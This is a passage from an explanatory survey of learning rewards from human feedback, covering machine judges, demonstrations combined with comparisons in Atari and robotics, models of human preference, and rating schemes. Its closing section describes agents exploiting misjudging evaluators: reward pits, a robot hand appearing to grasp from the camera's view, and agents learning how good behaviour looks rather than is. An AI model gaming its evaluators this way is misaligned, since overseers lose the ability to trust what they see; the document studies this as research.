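| Pairs, with analysis first (RL-VLM-F) | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of four, used whole | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 728 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| True reward | none | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Training on the model's judgements worked as well as training on the true reward for opening the drawer, but produced only about half as many successes on the other two tasks. Using rankings whole brought no reliable gain over splitting them. The largest difference, 26% against 7% on the button task with five images, was no longer significant after correcting for multiple statistical tests. With a quarter as many questions on the drawer task, average success fell to about half, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%.

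A machine judge saves little human time on one run, because a person could answer 728 pairwise questions in 36 to 61 minutes. But the main comparison took 120 runs and about 98,000 calls to the model. Even at three seconds a call, people would have needed at least 80 hours to do the same work. A machine judge saves the most time when researchers need to train many agents or repeat an experiment.

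The researchers also had to make the scenes easy to judge. They tried several camera positions, made the robot arm transparent so it would not hide the object, and chose tasks whose success is visible in a still image. The models they tried had trouble with more complex scenes, especially grasping, which also fooled OpenAI's human evaluators in the example from the first section. Still images would be of little use for judging a hopping robot. The choice of model also matters. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, no policy succeeded at a simple reaching task.

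### Judgements that are hard even for experts

Even experts disagree about many of the questions that people would like machines to answer, unlike factual questions such as whether a drawer is open. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

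Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another on an estimated 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements they were highly confident in. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the scores also differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even 60% may not be much better than guessing.

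Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

By the formula at the start of this section, a label that is right 77% of the time carries about 0.22 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time carries 0.03. If all errors were independent, seven or eight of the model's labels would be worth one expert's label, and the model would still be much cheaper. But a model's errors can follow a pattern. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same research question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs that addressed different questions. If those are part of the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, where guessing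 would match about 9. More labels from the same model on such pairs would not correct the error.

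## Do demonstrations and comparisons work better together?

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. An agent that starts with random moves almost never gets that far. A person comparing clips of its play sees only early failures and so can't guide it towards success. Learning from a recording of somebody playing well gets the agent past this obstacle. But an agent that only copies a person can't play much better than that person, and usually plays worse. Comparisons don't impose this limit, because people can recognise play that is better than their own.

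Comparisons are also less tiring. In tests by Merker and colleagues, people who corrected a robot by guiding it with their hands rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, while people who answered comparison questions rated it at 3.8. Each group had only 12 people, but the difference is large, and the researchers found no sign that the questions took more mental effort.

### Learning from recordings when the score is known

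Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, started with an easier case, in which the agent knows the game's real score. Their network estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in situation s. This is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate towards

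r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

This goes wrong when the network has only recordings to learn from. The operator took only one action in each situation, so the network can't use the recordings to correct its value estimates for the other actions. Some of these estimates will be too high by accident. Because the formula uses the highest estimate, the error spreads to earlier situations.

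Hester and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which applies only to the recordings:

loss = highest of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, operator's action)

The margin is 0 for the operator's action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the operator jumped, and the network values jumping at 5.3 and going left at 5.0. The loss is (5.0 + 0.8) − 5.3 = 0.5, and training pushes the two values apart until jumping leads by at least 0.8. The agent then imitates the operator, but because its values also fit the game's score, it can keep learning by trial and error. The recordings stay in its memory permanently, and it revisits them more often than its own experience.

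The experiments covered 42 Atari games, with 3 to 12 episodes of human play for each. In the first million steps, the agent trained with demonstrations scored higher than a comparable agent without them in 41 games. The agent without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent with demonstrations beat the best human episode in 14 games. An agent trained only to imitate scored below the demonstrator in all 42.

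### Replacing the score with comparisons

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same algorithm but hid the score and learned a reward from comparisons instead. Their procedure was:

1. An expert game tester records three to nine episodes.
2. The agent trains on the recordings by imitation.
3. The agent plays, and a program draws 500 pairs of clips from this play, each clip 1.7 seconds long.
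4. A teacher compares the clips in each pair.
5. Optionally, the program pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the recordings and labels the recording as better.
6. The reward model trains on all the labels.
7. The agent trains on the recordings again, this time with rewards from the reward model, because the Q-learning losses need them.
8. In each of 500 rounds, the agent plays 100,000 steps, the teacher compares new pairs, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set.

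The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Even the full schedule covered less than 1% of the agent's 50 million steps. In most runs the teacher was a program that knew the real score. Contractors did about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in three.

These average scores come from runs with the full schedule. Runs in the "both" column used the automatic labels from step 5, and the last column is for the same kind of agent trained on the real score.

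| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Both | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
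| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

According to the paper's abstract, the combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. According to the results section, it did so in eight, all except Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues call the agents superhuman in Pong and Enduro.

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. About a fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement, and using half of them worked about as well as using them all.

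However, no game showed both of the hoped-for benefits. In Pong and Enduro, agents trained with comparisons alone did at least as well, so demonstrations can't explain the superhuman scores. In the four games where demonstrations helped most, the agent stayed well below the expert. The comparisons don't always cause this shortfall. In Montezuma's Revenge, even the agent given the real score reached only about a seventh of the expert's average.

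The saving in human time is more convincing. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the time people needed to bring an agent to a given level of performance. At their rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the full schedule of comparisons takes about nine hours, while the demonstrations for each game last 12 to 84 minutes. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the shortest schedule (about 2.9 hours of human time) did better than one with the full schedule and no demonstrations (9.1 hours). But an hour from an expert player may cost more than an hour from a contractor who only judges clips.

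### When the combination hurts

The expert was a fairly poor player of the racing game Enduro, and the margin loss kept pulling the agent back towards the expert's actions after it had found better ones. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing this loss out during training. The Enduro score rose, but the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell because those agents still needed the guidance. Whether to phase out the loss therefore depends on how good the demonstrator is compared with what the agent could achieve, which is hard to know in advance for a new task.

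In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt the agent's performance. Good players dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so the ball bounces behind it and destroys many bricks. None of the recordings showed this, yet every automatic label marked the recording as the better clip.

In Private Eye, by contrast, the expert played very well, and adding comparisons made the agent much worse than pure imitation. Points are so rare in this game that most pairs of clips contain none, so the teacher rates them equal. The reward model then has little to learn from, and reinforcement learning on a poor reward presumably leads the agent away from the good play it has copied. The automatic labels largely fixed this, probably because they gave the reward model examples of successful play.

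The method was also fragile. At one point, the program covered the score in slightly different places in the recordings and in the agent's view of the game. This mismatch reduced scores to zero in the games where the agent relied most on demonstrations.

### Ranking poor demonstrations

Recordings of a poor demonstrator can still be useful if someone ranks them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version of this idea called T-REX. Suppose three Breakout recordings destroy 5, 10 and 15 bricks, and are ranked in that order. A reward for each destroyed brick explains the ranking and predicts that destroying 100 would be even better. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would treat all three recordings as nearly optimal. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which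 would score the recordings equally.

T-REX trains a reward network on the ranked pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trains an agent on the learned reward. Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, so for most games T-REX uses 6,000 pairs of clips cut from the recordings, with each clip 50 to 100 observations long. The clip from the better recording never starts earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. This avoids comparing the beginning of a good game with the end of a bad one, and encourages the network to give more reward as the game progresses.

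The recordings came from agents in an early stage of training. In one set of runs the researchers ranked them by true score. In another, they paid online workers to compare the videos and took the majority answer from six labels per pair. The scores are the best of three training runs:

| Game | Best recording | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
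| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight games when trained on the true ranking, and in five when trained on the workers' ranking. The workers agreed with the true order on 59% of pairs in Enduro, where the agent learned nothing useful, and on 88% in Breakout.

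Some of these successes were partly luck. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the real score poorly, but the agent happened to find a repeatable trick for scoring points that was not in any of the recordings. In Pong, the network came to rate long games with no clear winner highly. The method also failed in games that require finding a way through a maze while balancing several goals. With recordings of novice players, it beat the best novice in three of five games, but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600.

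Brown, Goo and colleagues compare their method, T-REX, with that of Ibarz and colleagues, which learned from demonstrations that were on average 38 times better. T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, and lower in Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. It needed at most 66 comparisons, while the other method used 6,800. The two projects used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, which can matter more than the feedback. In Beam Rider, for example, the 2017 method scored 10,000 with 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations, well above both projects' scores.

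On Hopper, the T-REX agent covered a distance of 15.1, nearly matching the 15.9 of an agent trained on the real reward. The best recording covered 3.7. On the four-legged Ant, T-REX did much worse than the better set of recordings, at 7.3 against 54.6.

The ranking doesn't have to come from a person. T-REX also worked on Hopper when the researchers sorted the recordings by how long the recorded agent had been training, assuming that later attempts are better. A follow-up called D-REX creates a ranking by disturbing the demonstrations, according to *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

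### One demonstration, then questions

Collecting thousands of comparisons is rarely practical on physical robots. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the distance to a goal and the height of the robot's hand. Its method, DemPref, starts by treating all weights as equally likely, then raises the probability of weights that give a demonstration a high score. The program then chooses comparisons to distinguish between the weights that remain plausible.

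In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions gave as good an estimate of the weights as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft, and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. Using three demonstrations sometimes improved the estimate further, but made it worse on the robot arm. Good demonstrations are hard to produce on that task, and several poor ones lead the program to assign more probability to the wrong weights.

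Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option beside the two new clips in each question. The person ranked all three, and the top-ranked one went into the next question. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each used two systems, one with five demonstrations and the other combining one demonstration with 15 questions. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that a simulated person would do about equally well with both. The participants significantly preferred the combined system and the behaviour it produced (p = 0.02 for each). With demonstrations alone, the robot often gave so much weight to avoiding the obstacle that it didn't try to reach the target when the obstacle was closer than in training. People did not find the combined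 system easier, though. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes of waiting in all.

One reason to ask questions after collecting demonstrations is that this order provides at least as much information as the reverse, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves. A demonstration is equally informative no matter when the person records it, but a program that has already seen it can choose better questions. The proof assumes that the operator makes the kind of errors the model expects, and the three poor demonstrations on the robot arm show what can happen when that assumption is wrong.

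The same paper found a flaw in how Palan and colleagues chose questions. Their rule favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, so it gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical clips. The paper's replacement rule also accounts for how sure the person would be of the answer, so it prefers questions whose answers are hard for the program to predict but easy for the person to give. With this rule, the program can also stop asking when the next question would take the person more effort than it is worth.

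### Using both kinds of feedback throughout

An agent trained first on demonstrations and then on comparisons may forget what it learned from the demonstrations. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, therefore train one reward model on both at once. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a good demonstration as better than anything the agent has done so far, and a deliberately bad one as worse. It adds these rankings to the ordinary comparisons and updates the rankings as the agent produces new behaviour.

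On four simulated tasks, LEOPARD clearly beat both the usual two-stage procedure and an earlier method that combines demonstrations and comparisons. No single mixture of feedback was best on every task. With the total amount of feedback roughly constant, good demonstrations alone worked best for Ant and a lunar lander, while adding comparisons worked best for HalfCheetah. The demonstrations came from agents already trained on the true reward, so they were hard to improve on. With a weaker demonstrator, the assumption that demonstrations are always better than the agent's behaviour could cause the same problem as in Enduro.

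A similar assumption limits the theory. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, clone the demonstrations and then use comparisons to search only among policies close to the clone. With n demonstrations and T rounds of comparisons, they prove that the total shortfall from the best policy is, apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, at most

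√T × √ln(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ)

In this formula, γ is the probability of the rarest situation that the expert visits. More demonstrations shrink both terms, but the first term shrinks slowly until demonstrations outnumber comparisons. With 1,000 rounds, the factor √ln(1 + T/n) is 2.1 for 10 demonstrations, 0.8 for 1,000 and 0.1 for 100,000. The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from the best possible policy, so it explains how demonstrations make comparisons more efficient, but not how comparisons let an agent surpass its demonstrator.

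### The same sequence in language models

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. Given a quiz question, it may continue with more quiz questions, because these often follow in its training data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to later training, describes three further stages, in which the model imitates written examples of good answers, then learns from choices between pairs of its own answers, and finally attempts tasks that a program can check.

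The first two stages follow the same logic as the Atari experiments. Comparing two lists of quiz questions would reveal little about what makes a good answer, so the model first learns from examples until its answers are worth comparing. Ouyang and colleagues established this sequence in 2022 with InstructGPT. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they learned the reward from people's rankings of answers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people preferred InstructGPT to much larger models that had only received instructions in the prompt. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model plays a similar role to the margin loss in the Atari agents. However, the examples and rankings came from a narrow group of people, and the examples were almost all in English.

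The open recipe Tülu 3, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) adapts, uses written examples, then direct preference optimisation, then automatically checked tasks. The third stage needs no human judgement of individual answers, because it uses mathematics problems with known answers and instructions that a program can check were followed. *What Broke & Why* starts from models that have already been through the earlier stages and focuses on this kind of reward-driven training, which it calls "the last, hardest mile".

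Human judgement still matters where no program can check the answer, but its influence may be indirect. *Rufus-Air* (2026) has a preference stage but takes its rewards from an existing open reward model instead of collecting new human judgements. For this stage, it uses only the prompts from one well-known set of human comparisons, not the choices people made. *FLOORA* (2026), a model for architectural design, uses expert judgement more directly. It learns first from layouts that architects have edited, then from a reward that combines a preference model with automatic checks.

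A new form of imitation has also appeared at the end of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first trained separate specialist models by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with different reward signals for each field. It then used on-policy distillation, in which the final model produces its own answers and learns to match what the specialists would have done. This resembles DAgger, with specialist models in place of the human operator.

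These recipes give the order of the training stages but not how much each contributes to the finished model. Anthropic's *claude fable 5* lists public and private datasets and synthetic data among the training material, but this list doesn't separate human from machine judgement. Counting human labels would not show how much human judgement contributed, because a reward model trained once on people's choices can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

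## What does a choice between two clips reveal about what a person wants?

Most programs that learn from comparisons assume that people favour the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose a car loses one point per step until it reaches its goal, which is five steps away. In one clip it drives three steps towards the goal, and in the other it drives three steps away. Both clips total −3, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but almost everybody would pick the first clip.

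### Judging decisions instead of points

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. This shortfall is the regret that contrastive preference learning also uses. In a task without chance events, it is

regret = best return from the start − (reward during the clip + best return from the end)

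The car's best possible return from its starting point is −5. After three steps towards the goal, it has two steps left, so the regret is −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0. After three steps away, it has eight left, so the regret is −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6. With these regrets, the usual formula predicts that people choose the first clip 99.8% of the time.

Summed reward can also mislead when a clip stops too early. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, so it includes no penalty. In the other clip, a car avoids a crash but loses points for a scrape. The summed-reward model ranks the first clip higher. It also gives a high score to buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. Under the regret model, buying the ticket is a mistake, because that model scores each action by its average result. The two models agree if both clips start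 in the same situation, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance.

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game. A van moves around a 10-by-10 grid, usually losing a point or two per move. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and both end the episode. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the person's actual choice.

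The regret model is therefore better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Some of the loss is unavoidable because people could also call two clips equally good, and the loss on such an answer is at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts. Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 choices or more, but the regret model did so more often with 18 to 90. The researchers had collected some of these choices only to help the summed-reward model, which produced worse driving than random moves without them.

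The regret model makes a demanding assumption of its own, that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Someone who doesn't know that a backflip starts with a crouch may rate the crouch poorly.

### Mistaking regret for reward

If people choose by regret, a program that assumes they choose by summed reward learns the wrong quantity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the program learns the negative of each action's regret. For the car, this is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. The program then trains the agent on these numbers as if they were rewards.

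If the numbers are exact, this doesn't change which policies are best, because the best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less. The agent also learns faster than with the true reward, because each score already reflects the action's long-term consequences. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why the usual method works so well despite describing people poorly.

The learned numbers contain errors, which matter if the agent can influence when an episode ends. If some round trip has a positive total, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it and never finishing. If every round trip has a negative total, the agent will always finish, even in tasks where it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared using the numbers as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action each time. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those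 the best round trip's total correctly predicted which approach would do better.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who judged only by points would call the car's two clips equal, and a program built on the regret model would wrongly infer that direction doesn't matter. Many simulated teachers judge only by points, so tests that use them may favour methods that assume summed reward. For a chatbot, where each "clip" is usually one complete answer, the regret and summed-reward models lead to the same calculations.

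### Scale, offset and context

Even unlimited comparisons can leave parts of the reward undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that the choices of someone who never makes a mistake can't reveal the reward's scale. This is harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But error-free choices can also leave the relative sizes of rewards unknown, and those matter when outcomes depend on chance.

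Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble that wins w points half the time and loses 10 otherwise. It should gamble only if w is more than 10. Someone who always picks the clip with more points ranks a win above playing safe, and playing safe above a loss, whether w is 9 or 11, so their choices don't show whether the agent should gamble.

Human error can supply the missing information, because people make more mistakes when two options are close. According to the Bradley-Terry formula, a person would wrongly choose the safe clip over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if w is 9, and once in 60,000 if w is 11. Measuring this would take an enormous number of answers, and occasional lapses of attention would hide the difference. The program also needs the correct formula for how errors depend on reward. Wang, Liu and Jin proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard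 RL?* that without it, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even with only two candidate formulas. It is much simpler to ask people whether the gamble itself is better than playing safe.

Comparisons of equally long clips also don't determine the reward's average level, or offset. If we add 2 to the car's reward at every step, each step earns a point instead of losing one, and the car does best by never arriving. Comparing clips of different lengths can reveal the offset. Skalse and colleagues' proof that noisy choices can determine the reward allows clips of any length. Another remedy is to add zero-reward steps after each episode ends. Choices based on regret don't have this problem, because an offset that changes the best actions also changes the regrets. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that unlimited choices of this kind, covering every pair of clips, determine the best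 policies.

A similar problem arises for language models when people only compare answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for that prompt changes none of the predictions. The comparisons show which answer is better for each prompt, but a score of 3 may mean something different for another prompt.

### When no score fits

There may also be no single score that explains the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, do not assume that people have a hidden score. They start from how often each option beats each other option in a given context. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce these frequencies exactly if and only if a single set of strengths gives the right odds for every pair in the data. This condition holds, for example, when the preferred answer is drawn from a pool of good answers and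 the rejected one is drawn independently from a pool of bad answers. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the good pool to its frequency in the bad pool. The condition may fail if somebody produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then no longer independent.

Training recovers the true frequencies when the condition holds, data are unlimited, and the network can represent the score. Otherwise it finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when a score could fit the data and 6.6 points when none could.

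People who disagree can produce data that no score fits, even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose three passengers rank three styles of driving:

| Passenger | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fast | Smooth | Scenic |
| Ben | Smooth | Scenic | Fast |
| Cleo | Scenic | Fast | Smooth |

Three passengers vote two to one for the fast style over the smooth one, smooth over scenic, and scenic over fast. If researchers show every pair equally often, the reward that best fits these votes gives all three styles the same score. This matches no passenger's preferences, because each has a clear favourite. If the researchers show fast against smooth much more often than the other pairs, fast gets the highest score.

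Pooling can also hide disagreement when there is no cycle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy. If 60% of people prefer detail, the pooled reward slightly favours it, and a model that maximises this reward will give detailed answers to everyone.

### Goals that do not need a reward

An alternative is to look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, called a von Neumann winner. In the example, this policy chooses each style a third of the time. Against a car that always drives fast, it ties when it drives fast, wins two votes in three when it takes the scenic route, and wins one in three when it drives smoothly, which averages to half. Always using the same style would lose two to one against one of the others. A von Neumann winner always exists if the policy may choose at random. But which policy wins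 depends only on how many people prefer each option, not on how strongly they feel.

Wang and colleagues studied how much practice and how many questions an agent needs to learn such a policy. They first considered people who do have an underlying reward. In that case, learning from comparisons takes no more practice than learning from the reward itself. Their program keeps a set of plausible rewards and sends people a question only when these rewards differ on a new clip. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how long the agent practises. In tasks with few situations and actions, their bound on the number of questions quadruples when the acceptable error halves.

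Without an underlying reward, the problem becomes a game between two learning agents, each trying to behave in ways that people prefer to the other's behaviour. When both agents follow the policy called the von Neumann winner, neither can win more often by changing its policy. If people judge only how an episode ends, each agent can run a standard algorithm independently, and the computation is manageable for small tasks. Finding the von Neumann winner requires a more elaborate algorithm when people judge the whole episode.

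A simpler goal is the Borda winner, the option that wins most often against a random opponent. It also always exists, but it depends on which other options are available. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. Then A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B is the Borda winner, but A would be the winner if C were removed.

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, studied this goal when the program shows two options at every step and the pair shown affects what happens next, as on a recommendation page. They allowed people's preferences to change arbitrarily between episodes. In the worst case, even the best possible algorithm has a total shortfall over T episodes that grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Halving the average shortfall therefore takes eight times as many episodes, compared with about four times as many rounds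 in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' analysis, which assumed a fixed reward. One reason it takes so many episodes is that the program has to keep showing random pairs to estimate the Borda scores, and these pairs can lead to worse situations later in the episode.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

Rating each clip can show that both are bad, which a comparison can't. A choice among four grades also carries up to two bits of information, while a choice between two clips carries at most one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced R4, a method that learns from such grades. It takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted return, and averages the squared differences between rank and grade to get the loss. For example, if clips with grades 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. R4 uses only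 the order of the grades, so people don't have to space them evenly.

Eight people took part in the human study. Six graded 100 clips of Hopper, and seven graded 100 clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target. Agents learned faster and earned higher returns with R4 than with an earlier rating method. The participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. They didn't compare pairs of clips, so the study can't show whether ratings work better for people than comparisons do.

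Kharyal and colleagues tested ratings against comparisons only with simulated teachers, whose ratings were perfectly consistent. R4, which uses ratings, learned significantly faster than all the other methods on three of six tasks and reached higher final returns on four. The other methods included PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, which use comparisons. Every method received the same number of answers, although a comparison requires watching two clips.

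The human ratings were much less regular. People used anywhere from 4 to 12 grades and often gave different grades to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal and colleagues interpret the differing grades as evidence of preferences that the true reward doesn't capture, but the raters could also have been inconsistent. They trained a separate reward model for each person, so they didn't have to decide whether one person's 3 out of 4 matches another's 9 out of 12.

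Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but rated the rejected option higher. Asking for ratings instead of comparisons may therefore change what the agent learns to do.

### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit a preference model instead of finding a model that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game: showing people each clip's total reward or regret, training them to work it out, and changing the question. To encourage people to judge by summed reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". For regret, they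 asked which path "reflects better decision-making". They asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?"

| Change | Target model | Did choices move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
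| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the numbers isn't practical because it requires knowing the reward the program is supposed to learn. The other experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game exhausted the participants. There was also less room for improvement. In the new game, untrained people's choices fitted the regret model better than trained people's choices fitted the summed-reward model.

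Ghafouri and colleagues raise a general objection to treating such answers as people's real preferences. People often form an opinion only when asked, and the wording of the question can affect it. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. In existing data on chatbots, removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If rewording a question changes people's answers, the program may be learning the effect of the wording instead of what they want.

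This is less of a worry in the delivery game, because the researchers had taught everyone the same point values and could check the learned rewards against them. The two new questions are also about different things, so people should answer them differently. "Which path do you prefer?" could be read as either question.

This check isn't possible outside such experiments, because nobody knows the true reward. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one option is clearly better. They are more concerned about questions of value, such as whether a piece of advice is harmful. Researchers can test for unstable answers by repeating questions later or in different words. But these tests wouldn't detect a person who always takes "helpful" to mean informative while others take it to mean emotionally supportive.

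## What happens when people misjudge and the agent exploits it?

An agent that learns from people's judgements can earn a high predicted reward and still behave badly. People may misjudge behaviour they can see, or judge sensibly but miss something they weren't shown. The reward model may also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. Collecting more labels helps mainly with this last problem.

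### Rewarding promising moves instead of results

Ibarz and colleagues got clearly worse agents from contractors' labels than from simulated ones in three Atari games: Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors' labels worked better only in Beamrider.

The contractors accidentally mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, so the researchers also made the simulated teacher give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates like the contractors' made little difference in most games. Montezuma's Revenge was an exception, probably because few of its clips contain any points, so each wrong answer about those clips matters more.

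Other errors were systematic, so more answers from the same people would not cancel them out. In Breakout and Pong, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Under the resulting reward, the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, although dying costs no points, and the agent became passive. Someone who mainly wanted the character to survive would have been right to answer this way, so part of the gap between people and the simulated teacher is a disagreement about the goal.

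The contractors also tried to help the agent explore. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent keeps repeating a fruitless movement. The reward model receives only the last four frames, so it usually can't distinguish the first step towards a door from the fiftieth. If it rewards each step towards the door and doesn't penalise steps away, pacing back and forth earns more reward than going through it.

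Rewarding progress sometimes works, as it did in Enduro and on the Ant robot in the 2017 experiments. The danger is greatest when the agent can collect the same reward for progress repeatedly without finishing the task. Ibarz and colleagues had only one training run with human labels for each game, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the behaviour in the three games fits their explanation.

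### What the judge cannot see

OpenAI's robot hand seemed to grasp an object when seen from the camera's angle, but it wasn't really holding it. Even a careful judge could have given the wrong answer, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. To help people estimate depth, OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene, but someone first had to discover that the grasp wasn't real.

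*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general analysis of what happens when a judge sees only part of the situation. It assumes the judge forms a belief about what probably happened, then prefers the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief. A program built on the false assumption that the judge saw everything then learns how good the behaviour looks to the judge rather than how good it is.

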